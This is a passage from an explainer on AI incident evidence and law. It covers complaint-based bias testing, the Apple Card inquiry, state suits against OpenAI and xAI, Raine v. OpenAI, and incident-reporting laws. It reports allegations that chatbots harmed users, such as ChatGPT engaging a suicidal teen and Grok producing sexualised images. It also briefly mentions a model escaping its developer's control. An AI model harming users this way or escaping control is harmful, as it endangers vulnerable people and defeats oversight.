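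The researchers tried this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. When they ran the test on the reports in order of arrival, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. Published studies identified young men as the most affected group only later. But the researchers had the advantage of already knowing which side effect to look for.

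They also tested the method on mortgage refusals at three large lenders, a harder case in which they had to simulate who would complain. The gambling test needed an average of about 4,600 to 16,400 reports to flag a group at a threshold of 1.8, depending on who complained, but only about 400 to 640 at a threshold of 1.2.

The main weakness is that nobody knows b. In the least favourable mortgage simulation, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per unfair refusal as the average. If b were 2 in the bank example, the lower limit on the women's relative risk would be 0.875, and the reports could no longer show that the bank treated them worse than average. Publicity can also change b quickly. After a famous man complains that a credit card is unfair to his wife, more women will probably report low limits, regardless of how the lender treats them.

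Some people can also flood a reporting scheme with false reports, while others may never hear of it. A company that runs its own scheme can keep the results to itself, and an outside group that runs one may run out of money. Dai and colleagues give the example of UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay, which no longer exists.

### Apple Card and the lender's records

The Apple Card complaints of November 2019 were not enough to establish whether the card discriminated. New York's Department of Financial Services was better able to find out because it had legal power over the lender, Goldman Sachs. The department examined thousands of pages of records, questioned the bank and Apple, interviewed complainants, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants.

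In March 2021 the department reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Applicants with similar credit records generally got similar results whatever their sex. For the individual complaints the department reviewed, the bank could point to lawful reasons for its decisions, such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments.

A small sample can't explain this result. If half of the 400,000 applicants were women, a gap of half a percentage point in approval rates would be about three times the standard error, so the department could have detected a gap that small.

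As the couples had reported, some husbands and wives who shared their finances did get very different credit limits. But the finding counts against their explanation that the lender treated women worse than men with the same credit record. Many spouses assumed that a shared household meant a shared credit record, but lenders assess each applicant separately. If the mortgage and the oldest cards are in the husband's name, the wife may have a thin record even though she has helped pay every bill.

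The department compared people with similar credit records, so its analysis can't detect any disadvantage to women that is already in those records. The department acknowledged that access to credit remained unequal, and criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. About a month later, Apple announced that spouses would be able to share an account and build credit together. The complaints may have contributed to that, although the timing doesn't prove it.

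Outsiders can't repeat the department's analysis because the applicants' data are private. They have to trust its choice of method, which is one reason the TechCrunch writer's criticism is hard to settle. The AI Incident Database still accurately lists the case as alleged discrimination, but a researcher who tallies entries without reading them would count it as a harm.

### What a lawsuit establishes

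A court makes a *finding* when a judge or jury decides a disputed fact on the evidence, but people often cite lawsuits as though they were findings. A complaint, the document that starts a case, contains only *allegations*. If the company asks a judge to dismiss the case, the judge normally assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so a case that gets past this stage has not been proved. A *settlement* ends a case by agreement, usually with no admission of fault.

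Most prominent chatbot cases haven't reached a finding. In October 2024 a mother brought the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and several others. The settlements leave open whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

### Oregon's suit against OpenAI

On 17 November 2026 Oregon sued OpenAI in a state court, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT as safe for children. The state is asking for stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield cited incidents across the country and said that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit.

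The state's press release, Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026), refers to "multiple studies" of ChatGPT's harmful messages to children. CCDH says its tests with simulated teenagers are helping the case. Such tests suit a consumer-protection claim better than a wrongful-death claim. A state can show that a company misled parents by comparing the company's promises with what the product does, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death.

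OPB reports that Oregon alleged ChatGPT for Teens did not alert parents when a young user asked about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. As a general claim, this goes further than the outside tests support. Common Sense Media and CCDH both received a few alerts, though none reached CCDH's American parent account. Oregon's argument would be stronger if it relied on the number and timing of the alerts instead of claiming there were none.

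OpenAI did not immediately respond to OPB. It had answered earlier state suits by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Its formal answer to Oregon was not yet due in early December, since defendants in Oregon normally have 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint.

Oregon was following other states. Florida sued in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight had shared lawyers and that large passages of their complaints were identical. The eight suits are therefore closer to one investigation than to eight, and their number adds little to the evidence. They also rely on whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about its autonomous agents, evidence that outside testers can't produce.

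Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reports that a federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman to the state courts in September. The ruling concerns only where the case will be heard, so it isn't evidence about whether Florida's allegations are true.

### The Grok suits

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon each sued Elon Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that both attorneys general accuse the companies of avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) adds that the alleged harms include child abuse material. Virginia is suing SpaceX, X and xAI under its consumer-protection law. The state alleges that they misled millions of Virginians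 about Grok's safeguards and wants up to $2,500 per violation, according to *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (Blair and Lewis, 2026).

The outside counts of Grok's images can support the claim that safeguards were weak, but they may not determine the penalty. The maximum would be $250 million if a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, but $25,000 if it counted only ten misleading statements. CCDH's estimate of 3 million images covers all of X and can't be used to count misled customers or misleading statements. The companies' records of prompts and original photographs could help show how many of the people pictured had consented.

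The companies' formal answers were not yet due in early December either. In January Musk had blamed users who asked for illegal images, and X had restricted the feature. US courts generally don't accept a later fix as proof of earlier fault, because that would discourage companies from making fixes. But they may admit it to show that a fix was possible, if the company disputes this. AI Forensics' repeat test could then be useful, because it found far fewer revealing images after X's restrictions.

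### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a Californian, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents found the conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) describes a chatbot that was always available and "overwhelmingly friendly". According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family alleges that OpenAI could have identified and stopped the dangerous conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

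As in Allan Brooks's case, the complete chat log can settle what the user and the chatbot each wrote. The Raines counted 1,275 mentions of suicide in ChatGPT's messages, about six times as many as in Adam's. In its answer of November 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Both counts can be right, and they may overlap, since a message that recommends a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. A judge or jury who can read the messages in order doesn't have to rely on either total.

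The log can't show what OpenAI knew. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Through *discovery*, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, they could find out when the systems raised those flags, whether any employee saw them and what the company's rules required next. Steven Adler could only ask OpenAI whether ChatGPT was able to alert its staff, but a plaintiff can get a court to order an answer.

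Discovery is also hard on the family. OpenAI reportedly asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial. A company has a legitimate reason to look for other explanations of a death, but a request like that may deter other families from suing.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It says he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years, bypassed its safeguards and broke its terms, which required parental consent for users under 18. Some of these claims can be checked against chat logs and company records, but those records can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, so expert witnesses will probably disagree about causation.

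The case is now part of a larger group. On 3 February 2026 a judge ordered the coordination of 12 suits, including one by Brooks, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the plan and the Raines opposed it. Coordination should prevent contradictory rulings and repeated searches of the same records, but the order also paused the cases until a judge took charge of them. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that coordination is meant to streamline the work before trial. It filed four more suits in October and expected them to join the coordinated cases. By early December 2026 no court appeared to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam's death.

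ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that Florida also cites his death in its suit, to illustrate the danger to minors. Both suits therefore rest partly on the same death and on allegations that OpenAI disputes.

### Legal duties to report incidents

The Raines had to sue to get OpenAI's records. Some laws now require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities even if nobody sues, but these laws cover only part of what outsiders find.

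| Law | In force | What companies must report | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Since August 2025 | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed, mostly to December 2027 | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
| California's frontier AI law | Since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
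| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

An outsider can indirectly trigger the EU duty to report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives developers ten days to report a death after they learn that their model was involved. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in news reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. A well-documented entry in the AI Incident Database could therefore alert a company and start the ten-day period. But the company is the first to judge whether its model probably played a part, and it may decide that the model didn't.

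The EU Act also lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have reason to believe that a company has broken the Act. The authority must take complaints into account, but it doesn't have to investigate every one. The postponement of the high-risk rules matters most for people subject to risk scores in hospitals or welfare offices, because the reporting duty will cover almost none of those systems until the rules take effect.

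California also has a public reporting channel. Its Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review reports from the public. However, the law mainly covers disasters, such as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or a model that escapes its developer's control and injures someone. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify, and neither would Grok's images.

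The pharmacist's 12 dangerous answers would probably not trigger any of these duties, because nobody has yet been harmed by following the advice. If someone died after following it, the EU duty could apply to the chatbot's developer. The pharmacist's earlier report would then be evidence that the company had known about the problem, if the pharmacist had kept a dated copy.
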